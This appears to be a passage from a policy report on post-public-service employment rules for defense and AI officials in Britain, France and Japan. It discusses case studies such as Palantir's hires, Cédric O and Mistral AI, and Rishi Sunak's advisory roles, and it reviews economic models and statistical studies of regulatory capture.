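Penalties for employers avoid part of the recruitment problem, since a person considering a government post would face no new penalty. A company would have a reason to ask Ruth what conditions she is under and to keep her away from the ministry. But cautious companies might stop hiring former officials, which would also make public service less attractive. A defense ministry that cannot exclude its only supplier could still name it on a public register.

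The recruitment argument is stronger against long bans than against penalties for breaking a clear condition. A two-year ban burdens everyone who leaves, including honest people, whereas a fine for prohibited lobbying affects only those who break the rule. Honest people would still have reason to worry if the condition were vague, because few would want to risk a criminal record over whether a call about a late delivery had turned into a sales pitch. Doverty asked the government to simplify the rules as well as strengthen them. Adding penalties before clarifying the conditions would frighten careful people most.

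## What individual cases show

Official registers list a former official's old post, new job and any conditions on it. For some entries, advice letters or opinions also describe the official's dealings with the company while in office. Most of these documents are British or French. A Japanese general who joins an arms company needs no approval for the job itself, so no reviewer has to write such an account.

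### Two defense officials at Palantir

Palantir is an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments, and Britain's Ministry of Defence has bought from it for more than ten years. Laurence Lee was the ministry's second permanent secretary from March 2021 to May 2023, on loan from the Foreign Office. He was responsible for digital transformation, cyber security and relations with industry, and he worked on the ministry's 2022 AI strategy. He met Palantir nine times between June 2021 and February 2023. In November 2022 the ministry signed a three-year agreement with Palantir, worth £25 million a year. After Christmas, as his loan neared its end, Lee decided he wanted to work in technology. He approached Palantir, which offered him a post advising its chief executive on geopolitics.

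ACOBA concluded that there was only a limited risk of Lee's new job looking like a reward. The ministry argued that the agreement only merged its existing contracts with Palantir, that it had decided to do this before Lee arrived, and that a separate commercial team had handled the details. Lee said he had only pushed for the process to finish quickly, though he also oversaw some of the people involved. When Palantir asked him for funding for a tool to support Ukraine, he passed the request to the ministry's digital staff, who turned it down.

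ACOBA was less easily persuaded about inside information. The departments argued that Lee was not a technologist and so could not give Palantir an unfair advantage. ACOBA gave this some weight, but thought it hard to claim that he had seen nothing sensitive about the government's future needs. ACOBA was probably right, because a software supplier can gain more from knowing a customer's plans than from knowing how a rival's product works.

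ACOBA let Lee take the job on condition that he wait at least six months after his last day at the ministry. For two years after leaving government, he could not work on Palantir's British defense and national security business, contact the British government on the company's behalf, or use contacts in other governments to win it business. The six-month wait began in May 2023, when Lee returned to the Foreign Office and dealt only with personnel matters. It had been over for three months when ACOBA wrote its letter in February 2024, so it did not delay him. His restricted duties at the Foreign Office mattered more, since they cut him off from new information while he was still on the payroll.

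The timing of Lee's job search is harder to assess. In January 2023 Palantir briefed the ministry on its priorities and mentioned that it was hiring top talent. The ministry said that the company made Lee no offer in these meetings and that he did not meet it again, although ACOBA's account puts the last of the nine meetings in February. By then the large agreement had been in place for two months, so it could not have been a favor for an offer made at the briefing. But a Japanese official in Lee's position would have broken the job-seeking ban by approaching Palantir before May 2023, when his duties stopped involving the company. The British rules have no such ban, so ACOBA could only weigh the overlap along with everything else.

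Damian Parmenter had fewer dealings with Palantir. He was the ministry's director general for AUKUS, the defense partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and he met the company to learn how to attract private investment. In an earlier post, he had heard about its work on AI in the war in Ukraine. He stepped back from AUKUS in February 2025 and left the ministry in July, according to ACOBA's *Parmenter, Damian*. By September he had been cleared to join Palantir as a senior counsellor, with no waiting period.

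The Ministry of Defence recommended the standard conditions and a ban on Parmenter using his contacts in foreign governments to win business. ACOBA adopted these and added that for two years he may not advise Palantir on any part of the British defense sector or deal directly with the British government on the company's behalf. The ministry had the same facts and asked for less. This is some evidence that outside review, which senior military officers no longer have, makes a difference.

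Parmenter's job is to give the head of Palantir's British business "decision support" on international security. The condition therefore depends on the two of them, who regularly discuss defense, keeping British defense out of their conversations. Palantir promised that a company lawyer would brief Parmenter on his restrictions and that his closest colleagues would know about them. It had made almost the same promises about Lee. These steps may well help, because a colleague who knows the limits is less likely to ask for something forbidden, but nobody outside the company can check whether Palantir keeps its promises.

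### Other defense and intelligence moves

Lee and Parmenter are among many people Palantir has recruited from the British public sector. *The Palantir pipeline* (Young, Tucker and Cadwalladr, 2026), an investigation for the British news site The Nerve, counted 32 since 2012, and another 37 current staff who came from middle-ranking public jobs. Palantir's known government contracts over the same period are worth at least £670 million. Most of that money came from defense and health, as did more than two thirds of its government hires. Transparency International UK's research director told the reporters there was an "acute risk" of former officials abusing inside information and contacts. The reporters said they were not suggesting criminal wrongdoing by any individual.

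Palantir denied having a revolving-door strategy. It said that the 32 names covered about 15 years in which thousands of people had worked for it in Britain, that 14 of the 32 no longer did, and that six were veterans who deserved a second career. The list mixes full-time staff with paid advisers, members of the House of Lords and consultants hired through a lobbying firm. It also does not compare Palantir with other suppliers, so it cannot show that the company hires unusually many officials. The concentration in defense and health is equally consistent with Palantir wanting influence over its largest customers and with it wanting people who had used its software.

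Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a book about military AI, thinks Palantir looks for people in the middle ranks who have experience with its products. The public registers leave out most officials at that level.

Polly Scully, once a strategy director at the Ministry of Defence, now leads Palantir's British defense work, according to Young and colleagues. Progressive International's *The great Ministry of Defence to Palantir pipeline* (2026) quotes her telling a contact that she was "loving life at Palantir" but that the ministry still had a big place in her heart. Palantir, whose spokesperson had also worked at the ministry, replied that it requires staff to follow any advice given under the Business Appointment Rules, and that its two recent hires from the ministry had done so. Lee and Parmenter, who were more senior than Scully, had to stay out of British defense for two years.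 Any such limit on Scully may have expired before she took her present role.

Sir John Sawers, who ran the intelligence agency MI6 until 2014, was also on Palantir's list of paid consultants. Young and colleagues report that in 2019 he organized a meeting between the company's chief executive, Alex Karp, and Sir John Manzoni, then one of the leaders of the civil service. A lobbying ban would normally have forbidden that introduction during Sawers's first two years out of office, but it no longer applied after five. The OECD suggests that influence over former colleagues fades within a year or two, which does not seem to fit a former intelligence chief, though the evidence here is a single meeting.

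Other senior people went to arms and data companies within a year. The dates in the table come from ACOBA's *Borton, Nick* and *Docherty, Leo* (2025), and from the Civil Service Commission's *Lincoln, Paul* and its page on General Sanders. The last column assumes a standard two-year limit starting when the person left the post.

| Person and last post | Left | New job | Started or announced | Months of a two-year limit remaining |
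|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant General Sir Nick Borton, commander of the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps | June 2024 | Strategic adviser, Lockheed Martin UK | January 2025 | 17 |
| Leo Docherty, armed forces minister | July 2024 | Adviser, Palantir UK | February 2025 | 17 |
| General Sir Patrick Sanders, head of the army | December 2024 | Strategic adviser, STARK | October 2025 | 14 |
| Paul Lincoln, second permanent secretary, Ministry of Defence | May 2025 | Strategic adviser, Quantexa | January 2026 | 16 |

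All four spent between seven and ten months out of office before their new jobs started or became public. Several of the one- and two-star officers whose moves the Ministry of Defence approved in late 2025 started within days of leaving, or before they had formally left. Senior people may take longer to look for work, but their cases also went to an outside body, which may have slowed them down or made them more cautious.

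### Pilots recruited to train Chinese forces

Rules that rely on people applying for permission do little to stop a foreign state from recruiting them directly. In October 2022 the British Ministry of Defence warned that recruiters acting for China were offering large sums to serving and former British military pilots to train its armed forces. Officials believed that up to 30 former pilots had gone. Pilots who had been out of the service for more than two years did not need permission under the Business Appointment Rules, and officials accepted that the training did not in itself break British law.

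The ministry issued an alert to personnel and asked those involved to stop. Parliament then passed the National Security Act 2023, which created new offenses of obtaining or disclosing protected information for a foreign power. These offenses apply however long ago someone left the service, which suits a skill like air combat because a pilot's knowledge of Western tactics stays useful for years. But they do not forbid the job itself, so a prosecutor would have to show what the pilot passed on in a classroom abroad. In June 2024 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly warned that the recruitment was continuing.

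### A police intelligence officer and a football club

French law can block a job outright, even for someone of modest rank. In 2023 a sergeant in the police intelligence service in Nantes asked for leave to become director of safety and security at the professional football club FC Nantes. His superior, the prefect responsible for security in western France, refused in April. In June a judge in Rennes suspended that refusal and ordered the prefect to reconsider the request. The prefect referred the case to HATVP, which in July found the job incompatible with the officer's duties.

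The obstacle was the offense of pantouflage. An official commits it by working for, advising or investing in a private company within three years of supervising it, making or advising on contracts with it, or proposing decisions about its operations directly to the authority that makes them. It carries up to three years in prison and a fine of €200,000, or twice the proceeds if that is more. Only duties the official performed count. If Ruth worked in France, the offense would bar her from joining Aldane for three years, even if she had run the tender fairly.

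The officer had been his service's specialist on hooliganism. He assessed the risk of disorder before the club's matches and suggested how to police them, and the state could use his suggestions when it drew up agreements under which the club repaid some of the cost of policing. HATVP thought this created a substantial risk that he would commit the offense. The officer asked the Conseil d'État to overturn the opinion, arguing among other things that HATVP had in effect banned officials from working for any company they had dealt with.

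The Conseil d'État (2025) rejected his case on 6 June 2025. The judges held that HATVP must assess the risk that the elements of the offense might be present, so that neither the official nor the department faces an accusation, but does not have to establish that they are. They also found that HATVP had examined his actual duties and had not imposed a general ban. The ruling came two years after the job was due to start, so even a victory would probably have been too late to get him the post.

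The officer's link to a contract was weaker than Lee's. His assessments could have fed into the club's agreements with the state, whereas Lee pressed to complete a £75 million agreement with the company he later joined. A reviewer applying the French test to Lee would have had to ask whether his part in that agreement created a risk of prosecution, and might well have refused him. ACOBA instead asked whether a reasonable person would see the job as a reward, and decided that this was unlikely. The French test is easier to apply consistently, but it can bar somebody from a job over a fairly remote connection.

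### Cédric O and Mistral AI

The French test is much weaker when the company is new, as Cédric O's career shows. He was France's junior minister for digital affairs from 2019 until May 2022, and then asked HATVP about a series of jobs.

His first plan was a consulting firm. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) allowed it with reservations. O could not take as clients, or buy stakes in, companies he had dealt with in office in the ways the offense describes. Until May 2025 he could not work for or approach the ministries in charge of the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs. He also had to avoid each minister and adviser who had served alongside him until three years after they stopped working together. HATVP only suggested that he consult it before taking on other digital companies as clients or investing in them.

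In October 2022 he applied to join the board of Atos, a French computer services group, and HATVP refused permission. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) lists state subsidies to Atos in 2021 for quantum computing, 5G networks and cloud services. O's office had given opinions on this funding, and his staff had represented the finance ministry at the meetings about it.

In April 2023, through his consulting firm, O became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral AI, a French developer of large AI models. He advised it on public affairs until February 2024. The chair of a parliamentary inquiry gave these dates at a hearing where O gave evidence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). None of HATVP's four published opinions on O between 2022 and 2024 mentions Mistral.

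Mistral did not exist while O was in office, so he cannot have supervised it or advised on its subsidies. HATVP applied the same reasoning to the companies that O planned to create himself. But he had been the minister responsible for developing France's digital industry, and Mistral stood to gain from any policy that favored French AI companies. A senior British official who set up as a consultant would have had to ask about each client, whereas O could choose whether to ask. Staff of an international AGI body could be in a similar position, since a researcher or inspector might join a laboratory founded after they left.

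O's limits on contact still applied while he advised Mistral. They covered his old ministries but not the European Union institutions that were then negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reports that HATVP confirmed in June 2024, after months of questions about O's career, that it had opened a file on him. Opening a file is not a finding against him. At the 2026 hearing, O described himself as a co-founder of Mistral and argued for reserving part of public purchasing for European suppliers, but said he was not speaking for the company.

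HATVP approved two more of O's plans. It let him join the board of Artefact, a digital consultancy, after he attested that he had taken no relevant decision about it in office. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) accepts that statement as grounds for setting aside the criminal risk, subject to the judgment of the criminal courts. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) allows him to run a new education company in which he would own 49.5%, again with limits on clients and contacts. HATVP found no reason in this plan to doubt that he had guarded against conflicts of interest as a minister, and no risk of foreign influence. O told the hearing that the company uses AI, employs about 30 people and sells directly to parents, which gives him less reason to approach the state.

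### From Downing Street to AI companies

Rishi Sunak left office as British prime minister in July 2024, according to ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi*. In October 2025, his part-time advisory jobs with Microsoft and Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude models, became public. AI had been one of his priorities in office. He was the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and announced the government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests new models.

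He had few dealings with Anthropic. He held no one-to-one meetings with the company, though its chief executive attended a round table with him in May 2023, and the government made its agreements with Anthropic after he left. His government had closer ties to Microsoft. He announced the company's £2.5 billion investment in Britain and met one-to-one with OpenAI, whose largest investor was Microsoft. His government also passed a competition law that could hurt Microsoft's cloud business.

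The Cabinet Office knew of no decision that Sunak had made specifically about Anthropic or Microsoft. ACOBA concluded that the Anthropic job could not reasonably look like a reward, and it reached much the same view on Microsoft. But it noted that he had led policy on the whole sector, in ways that may have helped both companies indirectly. Transparency International UK had complained that British reviewers tend to overlook favors to a whole industry, though nothing in the letters suggests that Sunak did any.

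Sunak argued that his information was out of date after 14 months because the field moves fast and the new government has its own AI policies. He attributed Anthropic's interest to his background in finance and technology and his grasp of geopolitics. He also said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. That removes most of the personal reward, but it does not affect what he might know or whom he could contact.

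The two sets of conditions are almost identical. For two years after leaving office, Sunak could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this did not conflict with his work as prime minister. He could not lobby the government, work on bids for its contracts or initiate contact with it for the companies. ACOBA left out a ban the Cabinet Office had proposed on advising clients or investors with whom he had had material dealings. Its limit on subjects may have made that ban unnecessary. The time-limited conditions ended in July 2026, about nine months after the jobs were announced, but the ban on using privileged information has no end date.

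Anthropic had already hired Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff. He left Downing Street in May 2024 and joined the company's external affairs team a year later, according to ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). His role included helping Anthropic reach organizations across Europe interested in its work. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic* identified a risk that he would use private-sector contacts he had gained only through his government job. The usual lobbying ban would not address that risk, because it covers approaches to government.

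Matt Clifford, who had advised the government on AI, later joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. The openDemocracy opinion article *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* objected that British start-ups would now compete for public contracts against a lobbyist with every senior politician's phone number. Having those numbers breaks no rules, and "lobbyist" is the article's description. The objection about access is still reasonable, and British rules address access only through limits that expire.

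Published advice is a poor guide to staff who leave the AI Security Institute for a laboratory. The institute belongs to the science and technology department, which need not publish anything about researchers and engineers below deputy director. These staff test laboratories' unreleased models, so a laboratory might value their knowledge more than a former minister's.

### What the cases have in common

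In the British cases with full letters, the new jobs are described as separate from the British government. Lee's role was described as international, Parmenter's as focused on Europe and the Indo-Pacific, and Sunak's as internal to the companies. ACOBA relied on these descriptions and turned them into conditions. They may all be accurate, but the applicant and the employer write them, and anyone who has read earlier letters can see which kind gets approval.

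The reviewers also depended on people with an interest in the answer. O vouched for his own record with Artefact. The Ministry of Defence supplied most of the evidence that Lee had not influenced the Palantir agreement, and saying that he had would have cast doubt on its own purchase as well as on him. A reviewer could reduce this problem by requesting the original emails and meeting notes, or by asking a rival supplier whether the process had seemed fair.

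These documents record a risk, the reviewer's estimate of it and a promise about future conduct, but no harm. Elizabeth David-Barrett, an academic who studies corruption, told Young and colleagues that regulation assumes the danger comes after the official changes jobs, but that the relationship between official and company is itself the risk. ACOBA did look at past dealings, but only after Lee's nine meetings, when the only choices left concerned his next job. If a rule had required him to declare his interest in Palantir at once, the ministry could have taken him off work involving the company.

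### Why well-known cases mislead

Journalists cover companies and people that readers have heard of. Palantir is controversial because of its work for American immigration authorities and its handling of British health data, so reporters looked for its hires. Nobody has looked as hard at firms that sell the ministry fuel or office software. A list of Palantir's hires would look alarming even if every large supplier had a similar one. Press coverage also omits honest moves, such as an engineer returning to a former employer with no conflict of interest, because they aren't newsworthy.

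Publication rules also distort the sample. Nearly all the British letters that become public are approvals, and the police officer's case is known because he sued. Two of the five French decisions described here (40%) were refusals, compared with 3% of all the opinions HATVP issued in 2025 (HATVP, 2026). The best-known cases alone would suggest that Britain approves everyone and France refuses nearly half.

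## What economic models and statistical studies show

Economists start with theory rather than well-known cases. They ask what an official who wants a better-paid job would do in office, then look for the predicted pattern in thousands of contracts, loans or share prices.

### Two opposite predictions

If Ruth, the invented radar buyer, hopes to work in the industry one day, she could go easy on Aldane by scoring its bid generously or overlooking a late delivery. Economists call this regulatory capture. She could also bargain so hard that every radar firm notices her skill and wants to hire her. Economists call this theory signaling or schooling.

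American research supports both theories, in different jobs. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) lists studies in which patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. It also lists studies in which lenient bank regulators struggled to find private jobs and aggressive trial lawyers at the financial markets regulator found them more easily. This may be because any firm can watch a lawyer win in court, but few outsiders can judge a patent examiner's work. Ruth is more like the examiner, because only the ministry and the two bidders see how she runs a tender. If that reasoning is right, secrecy makes capture more likely in defense, because officials cannot show other employers how well they do their jobs.

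It is also hard to tell why a firm benefits from hiring an official. The anti-corruption research center U4 (2014) distinguishes a productive channel, in which the firm gains someone skilled who knows the regulations, from a rent-seeking channel, in which it uses the person to capture public money. Both can bring the firm more contracts, so a rise in contracts after a hire doesn't show which channel caused it.

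### How far a wait reduces the temptation

A small model can show how a waiting period affects Ruth's incentives. She earns £60,000 a year at the ministry, and Aldane would pay her £120,000. She plans to work for five more years, so moving to Aldane would earn her an extra £300,000 in total. Without an offer, she would stay at the ministry. Her chance of an offer from Aldane is 30% if she treats both bidders fairly and 50% if she favors Aldane. Favoring the firm therefore raises her expected earnings by 20% of £300,000, or £60,000.

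With a waiting period, her gain from favoring Aldane is

*G* = *q* × [*P* × (*T* − *w*) − *S* × *w* × (1 − *b*)]

where *q* is the added chance of an offer (0.2), *P* the yearly premium, *T* the years she has left to work, *w* the length of the wait in years, *S* her old salary, and *b* the share of that salary the state pays her while she waits.

| Wait | Gain if the state pays her full salary | Reduction | Gain if the wait is unpaid | Reduction |
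|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £60,000 | – | £60,000 | – |
| 6 months | £54,000 | 10% | £48,000 | 20% |
| 12 months | £48,000 | 20% | £36,000 | 40% |
| 24 months | £36,000 | 40% | £12,000 | 80% |

A fully paid wait costs Ruth only the premium for those months, so it reduces her gain by the same percentage however large the premium is. An unpaid wait also costs her a salary, which is a larger share of the gain when the premium is small. If Aldane offered only £15,000 a year more than the ministry, a one-year unpaid wait would eliminate the gain.

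The number of years left to work matters as much as pay. If Ruth had 20 years left, a two-year unpaid wait would reduce her gain by only 20%, and a paid one by 10%. The same rule is therefore a much stronger deterrent for a general of 58 than for an engineer of 40. Even with five years left to work, the three-month minimum for British permanent secretaries would reduce the gain by only 10% if unpaid and 5% if paid.

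The table assumes that Aldane still pays the full premium after the wait. If half of the premium were for contacts and inside information that are worthless after two years, a paid two-year wait would reduce her gain to £18,000 rather than £36,000. But if the job is a reward for a past favor, Aldane has no reason to pay less later, and the wait has only the weaker effect shown in the table.

Waiting periods also cost honest officials money. If Ruth is fair-minded and has a 30% chance of an offer from Aldane, the possible job is worth £90,000 to her on average. A two-year unpaid wait lowers that to £18,000, which may matter to someone deciding whether to join the ministry. A paid wait lowers it only to £54,000, but the state spends £120,000 on each person who waits.

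If officials win job offers by bargaining hard, a wait also weakens their incentive to do so. The same formula applies, with *q* as the extra chance of an offer from bargaining hard. The model leaves out Ruth's conscience, the risk of getting caught and any other work she might find during an unpaid wait. Leaving out other work overstates the cost of the wait for people with skills that many employers want.

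### Contracts in Japan

*Regulatory capture in public procurement* (Asai, Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2021) is the study closest to Ruth's position. It linked Japanese officials' moves to companies with the contracts those companies won, and found a pattern consistent with firms giving officials jobs in exchange for more contracts. The study compared each firm with itself at different times, so permanent differences between firms, such as size or reputation, could not produce this pattern.

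In an early version of the analysis, which covered construction projects, firms that hired an official became 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more likely to win a contract. This is a relative increase of 6.6–10.8%, which implies that firms won roughly one contract in nine without a hire. The effect would be too small to notice in any single tender, but it could add up over hundreds of them. The method can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a firm that decides to pursue more public work might hire an official and improve its bids at the same time.

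Asai and colleagues also concluded that the exchange involved the ministry as an organization and was not just a private deal between one official and one firm. This fits how amakudari worked. A waiting period for the retiree would do little to prevent such exchanges, because the favors come from people still in office.

In one criminal case, staff at Japan's Defense Facilities Administration Agency decided how much work to steer to companies based on the rank and age of the retirees those companies employed, according to UNAFEI, a United Nations institute in Japan that trains criminal justice officials. The case involved only one agency, which has since closed, but it suggests that the statistical pattern can come from deliberate planning.

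### Loans and non-profit contracts

*How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) uses the job notifications that Japan has required since its reform. They cover the first job of every retired national civil servant who reported one between 2009 and 2019. Of these retirees, 6,126 joined profit-making firms and 6,314 joined non-profit or public bodies. The highest-ranking officials went mostly to large listed companies, and many of the others went to non-profits that depended on ministry money.

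Incerti matched each firm that hired a retired official with similar firms that had not, and compared how their government loans changed over the following years. Firms that hired one held roughly ¥3 billion more in government loans two to three years later, but the difference disappeared by the fifth year. Only hires from the finance and economy ministries had this effect.

The loan result is suggestive but fragile. When Incerti required firms to resemble each other for two years before the hire instead of one, the overall estimate lost statistical significance. The estimate for the two economic ministries held up only in the year of the hire. A firm might well hire a former finance official partly because it is already negotiating a loan.

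For the non-profits, Incerti examined about 25,000 government contracts and subsidies. The Japan Forest Foundation, for example, took on 41 officials from the agriculture ministry in that decade and received 305 of the ministry's contracts, worth more than ¥2.5 billion. Across all non-profits, hiring officials for their first job after government had no measurable effect on contract values. But when Incerti counted every former official serving as a director at the time of the contract, he found that negotiated contracts were worth about ¥50 million more.

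Incerti suggests that officials wait out a two-year ban on joining bodies they used to deal with. This explanation fits the law poorly, because that ban never covered non-profits and ended with the reform. The two-year lobbying ban fits better, since a retiree who joined at once could not lobby old colleagues about contracts until it ended. If officials are waiting for the lobbying ban to end, it may be delaying the harm it is meant to prevent. But Incerti's second count, unlike the first, covers only directors, so seniority could explain the gap without any waiting.

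He also tested the contract values against Benford's law, a pattern in many natural datasets where about 30% of numbers begin with the digit 1 and fewer begin with each higher digit. Accountants use it to find invented figures. Competitive contracts fitted the pattern closely, while contracts negotiated with non-profits that employed former officials did not. This could mean that nobody bargained hard over those prices. The mismatch could also have a more ordinary cause, such as officials setting prices just under a budget limit.

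### Retired officials in Japanese banks

The longest-running debate among researchers is about Japan's banks, which hired many retired finance ministry and central bank officials. In *Did Amakudari Undermine the Effectiveness of Regulator Monitoring in Japan?*, Horiuchi and Shimizu (1998) modeled a repeated game between regulators and banks. Regulators supervise a bank leniently as long as it hires their retirees, and the bank keeps hiring them because regulators could become stricter. Neither side needs a written agreement because each would lose if the other stopped cooperating. Horiuchi and Shimizu tested the model on regional banks and concluded that the practice had made bank management less prudent.

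A rival explanation is that the banks were already weak when the retirees joined. *Monitoring the Monitors* (van Rixtel and Hassink, 2002) considers whether the authorities placed retirees on bank boards to watch over weak banks, as well as whether the jobs were rewards or a way for banks to buy influence. An earlier version found that retirees did tend to join banks with poor profits. If a ministry sends its people to banks in trouble, those banks will look worse than others even if the retirees do some good.

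This makes later results hard to interpret. Kawai and Ko (2023), in *The dark sides of institutionalized informal connections*, studied 92 regional banks between 1997 and 2004 and found that banks with former officials on their boards were less profitable. The retirees may have harmed the banks, or the ministry may have sent them to banks that were already less profitable. The same problem affects Incerti's data, in which firms that hired retirees earned less than half the return on investment of other firms.

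### What investors expect

Share prices offer another approach. When a listed company announces that it has hired a senior official, investors who expect it to gain will buy its shares. Researchers first estimate how the share normally moves with the market:

*R* = *α* + *β* × *M* + *ε*

Here *R* is the share's return on a given day, *M* is the market's return, *α* and *β* describe the share's usual behavior, and *ε* is the part the market doesn't explain, called the abnormal return. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, it would be expected to rise about 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If it rises 3% instead, the abnormal return is about 1.8%.

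Incerti applied this method to 47 newspaper announcements of jobs for Japanese vice-ministers and assistant vice-ministers. The average abnormal return was 1.24%, but the margin of error just included zero. Officials hired as advisers, managers or executives brought a gain of 2.16%, whereas those who became board directors brought almost none. This matches the views of some of his interviewees, one of whom said that directors from government "have no meaning". The sample is small, though, and two of the twelve other dates that Incerti tested as a check also showed significant movements, when chance alone would usually produce one at most.

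Luechinger and Moser's *The European Commission and the revolving door* (2020) examines companies that hired former members of the European Commission, the European Union's executive. It covers every commissioner who served during a 29-year period. The companies' share prices rose when the hires were announced, and rose more when the commissioner had left office less than two years earlier. According to *Do companies benefit from recruiting former EU Commissioners?* (2020), published by Moser's university, FAU, nobody had systematically tested before whether companies gained from such connections.

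The timing result is relevant to how long a waiting period should be, because it suggests that investors expect most of a former commissioner's extra value to fade within about two years. This agrees with the OECD's estimate of how quickly influence over old colleagues declines. But share prices reflect investors' beliefs, and investors may overrate a famous name. They may also value a commissioner's judgment, and a waiting period would only delay a company's access to it.

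The only statistical work here on defense officials covers the United States. Luechinger and Moser studied appointees to the US Defense Department under six administrations and found that a company's share price rose both when one of its executives joined the department and when a former appointee joined the company. The rises were larger for top government posts and for less expected announcements, and there was no effect on randomly chosen dates. American presidents fill thousands of posts with political appointees who come and go with each administration, so the result may not apply to career officials such as a British brigadier or a French armaments engineer.

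### British and French gaps, and a recent American finding

There is much less of this research on Britain and France. Incerti's review of studies linking former officials to gains for firms includes work on the United States, Brazil, South Korea and Japan, but none on British or French companies. He cites a 2024 British study by Rhys Andrews and Malcolm Beynon, which found that the revolving door is busiest in departments that control major policy levers. That finding shows which officials employers want, but not what firms gain from hiring them.

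The gaps in the British and French registers help explain this, because a researcher would have to reconstruct careers by hand before matching them with contracts.

American research suggests that such a study should also look at what happens after a contract is awarded. ProMarket's *New research shows the revolving door costs taxpayers billions* (2025), the researchers' summary of their work, reports that contracts awarded after a firm had appointed a former regulator were more than twice as likely to end in a renegotiation that raised the price. The effect was concentrated in simpler contracts, so complexity does not explain it. Someone who knows an agency's procedures can tell a firm that a low bid is safe because the price can go up later. A reviewer who checked only whether Ruth had scored the bids fairly would miss this, since Aldane could win honestly and then gain from a renegotiation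 two years later.

### The effect of a restriction by itself

Most of these studies measure the effect of hiring an official, so they provide little evidence on whether the rules work. One American rule bars officials from contacting their old agency for a year after leaving. It can be tested directly because it applies only to officials whose salary reaches a set threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found staff clustered just below the threshold, and estimated that in the affected agencies 31% gave up about $11,000 a year to stay there. Using a model fitted to these figures, they predict that abolishing the restriction would make regulators 1.3% more lenient and increase recruitment by 0.1%.

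The clustering is strong evidence that many officials protect their chances of a private job before they have any offer. The predicted effects are less certain, because nobody has observed them. The Gupta Governance Institute's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a summary of an earlier draft, gives almost 3% for leniency and 0.07% for recruitment.

The findings may also not apply to Britain, France or Japan. The American rule limits contact but doesn't delay the new job, so it is a much smaller burden on an official than a year without pay. British and Japanese restrictions depend on an official's grade or duties, which are harder to adjust than a salary. The agencies with the most clustering regulate well-paid industries such as finance. Their staff write rules and inspect companies, whereas a defense official like Ruth buys equipment.

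### Do the rules put people off?

The evidence from Britain, France and Japan consists of interviews, mostly with people who had already left. None of it compares applications for similar posts before and after a rule changed, which would be the best test.

Incerti interviewed 19 current and former officials and business executives in Tokyo between 2019 and 2022. Interviewees said that a widening pay gap made recruitment harder and that the promise of a later job was one of the few ways left to attract talent. He also cites a government survey in which officials in their twenties and thirties who wanted to leave most often blamed low pay and poor prospects for growth. If later jobs are a form of deferred pay, restricting them effectively cuts officials' pay unless salaries rise. In Britain, the head of the government's legal department similarly told the Financial Times in 2024 that she favored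 the revolving door because it helped recruitment.

French interviews suggest that the rules matter less than the job in people's decisions to leave the public sector. *Mobilités des cadres du public vers le privé* (2025), a study by Apec, an employment body for managers, draws on interviews with 34 managers and professionals who had left the public sector for private firms, seven of them from defense. They complained of slow decisions, poor recognition and limited prospects, and those on temporary contracts also complained of insecurity. Neither HATVP nor any waiting period appears in their reasons for leaving or their accounts of looking for work.

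These interviews are weak evidence that the rules are harmless. All 34 people interviewed had made the move, so the sample left out anyone whom HATVP or a manager had stopped, as well as people who had considered public service and decided against it. Many had also held jobs that would rarely raise a conflict of interest, such as running training or museum sales.

According to Apec, public-sector managers earned €3,796 a month after deductions on average, and private-sector managers earned €4,574, about 20% more. A public manager who moved for that premium with five years left to work would lose more from a one-year unpaid wait than they would gain from the higher pay. The premium varies widely, and a defense buyer with rare skills could probably get more, but the average explains why an unpaid wait might frighten even people whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

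One of the seven defense leavers illustrates the dilemma. He had worked as a civilian at the DGA, the state's armaments agency, and told the interviewers he had joined partly because the name would look good when he applied to industrial groups such as Thales and Airbus. A long ban on joining defense companies would probably have kept him out of the agency. But someone who arrives with a future employer in mind also has the strongest reason to please that employer, so the rules would deter the people who most need to be controlled. Most of the defense leavers thought their contacts had been decisive in finding a job.

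### What remains unmeasured in defense

No study discussed here measures whether a British, French or Japanese arms company wins more contracts, or gets better prices, after hiring a former defense official. Incerti's data come closest, since Japan's defense ministry had the second-highest share of retirees joining listed companies, after the finance ministry. But he tested for effects on those companies' government loans and share prices, not on contracts, which are what an arms maker mainly wants.

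Even with good records, the effect would be hard to detect. Suppose that hiring an official raised a company's chance of winning from 11% to 12%, roughly what the early Japanese construction estimates imply. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a simple comparison would need about 16,000 bids from companies that had hired officials and as many from companies that had not. Few defense ministries award nearly that many comparable contracts. Where a ministry has only one possible supplier, there is no losing bidder, and any favor would show up in the price, the specification or the tolerance of delays.

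These methods also can't show much about intelligence officials, whose most valuable asset may be knowledge of secret programs. A leak could help a company or a foreign state without changing any contract, loan or share price that a researcher can see. Defense ministries could study their contracts without publishing secret data by giving an independent statistician access to their files. The statistician could compare price increases before and after each supplier hired one of the ministry's staff.

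## Rules and cases in international organizations

A British or French official who leaves for a supplier usually stays within reach of the courts and press of the country that set the rules. An international organization has much less power over its former staff, who come from many states and may settle in any of them. National offenses such as pantouflage are aimed at a country's own officials, so someone who leaves an international agency for one of its suppliers may commit no crime anywhere.

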